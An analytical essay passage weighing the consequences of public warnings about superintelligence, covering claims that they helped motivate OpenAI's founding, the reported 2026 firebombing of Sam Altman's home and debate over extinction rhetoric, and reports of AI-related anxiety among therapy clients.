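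Transformer reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also partly motivated OpenAI's founding. Someone convinced that AI will be the most powerful technology in history, and that careless people will build it badly, may decide to build it carefully first. Good's 1965 paper combined the same hope and worry.

According to Transformer, many people in AI safety preferred to work quietly with researchers, executives and officials because they feared publicity might set off a race to build superintelligence. In hindsight, this may have been the wrong precaution, because the executives they spoke to were among the few people who could start or fund an AI company. If warnings speed up AI by recruiting builders, warning a billionaire in private is probably riskier than posting a YouTube video that gets a million views.

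Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings have increased investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. That explains 2023 well. But OpenAI made ChatGPT, and if Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped persuade people to found OpenAI, their warnings contributed indirectly to that investment.

No one can know how much difference this made. Altman's remark is one founder's opinion, and he had reasons to tease a critic and to suggest that even his opponents had helped him. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and Google had the money and computers to develop it. Without OpenAI, another company might have released something like ChatGPT a few years later, or Google might have kept the technology inside its search engine for much longer.

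The warnings also recruited most of the people who now work on making AI safe, which makes their overall effect even harder to judge. Suppose that with the warnings, superintelligence arrives after 10 years and the field has 100 safety researchers throughout, for a total of 1,000 researcher-years. Without the warnings, it arrives after 15 years. If only 20 people had worked on safety during those 15 years, the total would be 300 researcher-years, so the warnings helped even though they made superintelligence arrive sooner. If 80 people had taken up safety research anyway as AI improved, the total would be 1,200, and the warnings did harm. These numbers are all invented, and nobody can observe the most important ones, because they depend on what would have happened if Bostrom had never written his book.

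The *Nature* editorial, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, raised the related worry that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to compete for them. This matters more for present outreach because a voter can't found an AI company, but a president who hears that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever built may want to have it first. The claim that AI will be incredibly powerful is the part of the message most likely to speed up a race if people remember nothing else. Campaigners can reduce this risk by explaining why they think a misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

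### The attack on Altman's house

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, setting an exterior gate on fire. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was injured at either place, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that officials hadn't said whether Altman was at home.

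The prosecutors' account of the motive comes from a federal criminal complaint. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says police found the defendant with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which allegedly called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. According to court filings, he also wrote about humanity's "impending extinction". The press release adds that a complaint contains only allegations and that he is presumed innocent.

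He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". His public defender said he was having a mental health crisis, did not want to harm anyone, and had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI. His parents said his mental health problems had begun recently. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge at a July hearing set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. People can plan an attack while psychotic, so both sides could be partly right. But if the lawyer is right about the psychosis, we can learn less from the case about how warnings affect most people.

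The campaign group PauseAI said that he wasn't a member and that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer reports that he had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord forum. It also reports that police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected with him, within 48 hours on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation.

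### Does absolute language contribute to violence?

Altman responded with a blog post, which SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In SFist's reading, he was referring to an unflattering New Yorker article about him, so he may have had personal criticism in mind more than extinction warnings. He also wrote that fear about AI was justified and that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern.

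Transformer made the argument about extinction more directly, suggesting that burning down a chief executive's house could look like the lesser evil to someone who believes that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Anyone who thinks it is right to kill one person to save many others could extend the argument to killing. The belief about superintelligence is worded much like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and it leaves no room for the possibility that the danger will pass.

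Less absolute language would still leave room for this reasoning. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and multiplies it by eight billion people gets 800 million expected deaths, still vastly more than one. The mistake is to infer from the size of the danger that violence would help. Killing one chief executive wouldn't stop his company or its competitors, and it would make governments less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears. The kind of international agreement MIRI wants depends on persuading those governments. Writers therefore do more to prevent violence by saying plainly that it is wrong and would fail than by only changing "will" to "may".

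Critics of absolute language still have a reasonable point. A statement that everyone will die soon unless somebody acts can create urgency without telling an individual what to do. Most people will respond by doing nothing, but campaigners now reach very large audiences. If a message reaches 100 million people and leads one in ten million to violence, that is ten people. One alleged attack can't show whether the true rate is close to that or zero, and no experiment could ethically find out.

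Many people who had no interest in superintelligence celebrated the attack. Transformer quotes Instagram users who joked about it or asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail, and compares them with the people who admired Luigi Mangione after the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in 2024. People in AI safety were quick to condemn the attack. The journalist Brian Merchant argued that its appeal went beyond AI safety, because people see billionaire AI executives as powerful and almost unaccountable. If he is right, anger about jobs and inequality could also lead to violence, and campaigners who talk about those subjects instead of extinction won't necessarily make executives safer.

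Transformer concludes that the movement raised the alarm before it had given frightened people enough ways to act politically. This is plausible, though the suspect had already found a campaign group's forum and, according to his lawyer, had argued for peaceful measures.

### Anxiety and despair

Public warnings may make far more people miserable than violent. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the other warnings from inside the companies, two therapists told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI (*How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, 2026). According to the article, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. But people can be concerned about AI without anxiety disrupting their lives, and much of the concern has little to do with extinction. The students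 in the article worried about privacy and relying too much on AI, and one therapist mentioned the job market.

KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. The figure covers every kind of worry about AI and comes from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and so has a commercial reason to publicise such findings.

Other therapists have described clients who worry about humanity's future. At a workshop in Oregon, the therapist Rachel Wood asked psychologists whether their clients raised existential concerns about AI, and about half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. Those concerns may not all have been about humanity's future, since Wood's own clients also grieve over how fast the world is changing and ask what they are still worth if AI does their work. Each psychologist who said yes may also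 have had only one such client.

The same article has the clearest case of a warning contributing to distress. A 32-year-old mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Her therapist helped by reminding her that she couldn't control some things. Her condition may have made her unusually vulnerable, and she was reacting to two disturbing things at once, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of the extinction warning.

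The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares anxiety about AI with depression about climate change. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, which summarises a New York Times report, she says people feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting would be futile. If she is right, warnings will be most depressing when they leave people with nothing to do. The therapists who spoke to CBS News advise anxious people to read less about AI and concentrate on what they can control. If people follow this advice, campaigners will lose part of their audience, probably including some of those who took the message most seriously.

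None of these reports compares people who saw a warning with similar people who didn't, so they can't show how much anxiety the warnings cause. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by adding a standard anxiety questionnaire to an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's and repeating the questionnaire a few weeks later. They should include a group that reads the warning along with a suggestion of something practical to do, since Roniger's hopeful article made readers more confident that regulation would work.

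A warning can be justified even if it distresses people. Telling patients that they have a serious illness will usually frighten them, but they can then choose a treatment. The comparison is weaker for AI because the danger is disputed and most people can do very little about it. A campaigner who thinks the danger is real can reasonably accept upsetting some readers, but has much less excuse for doing so by stating a higher probability than the campaigner believes.
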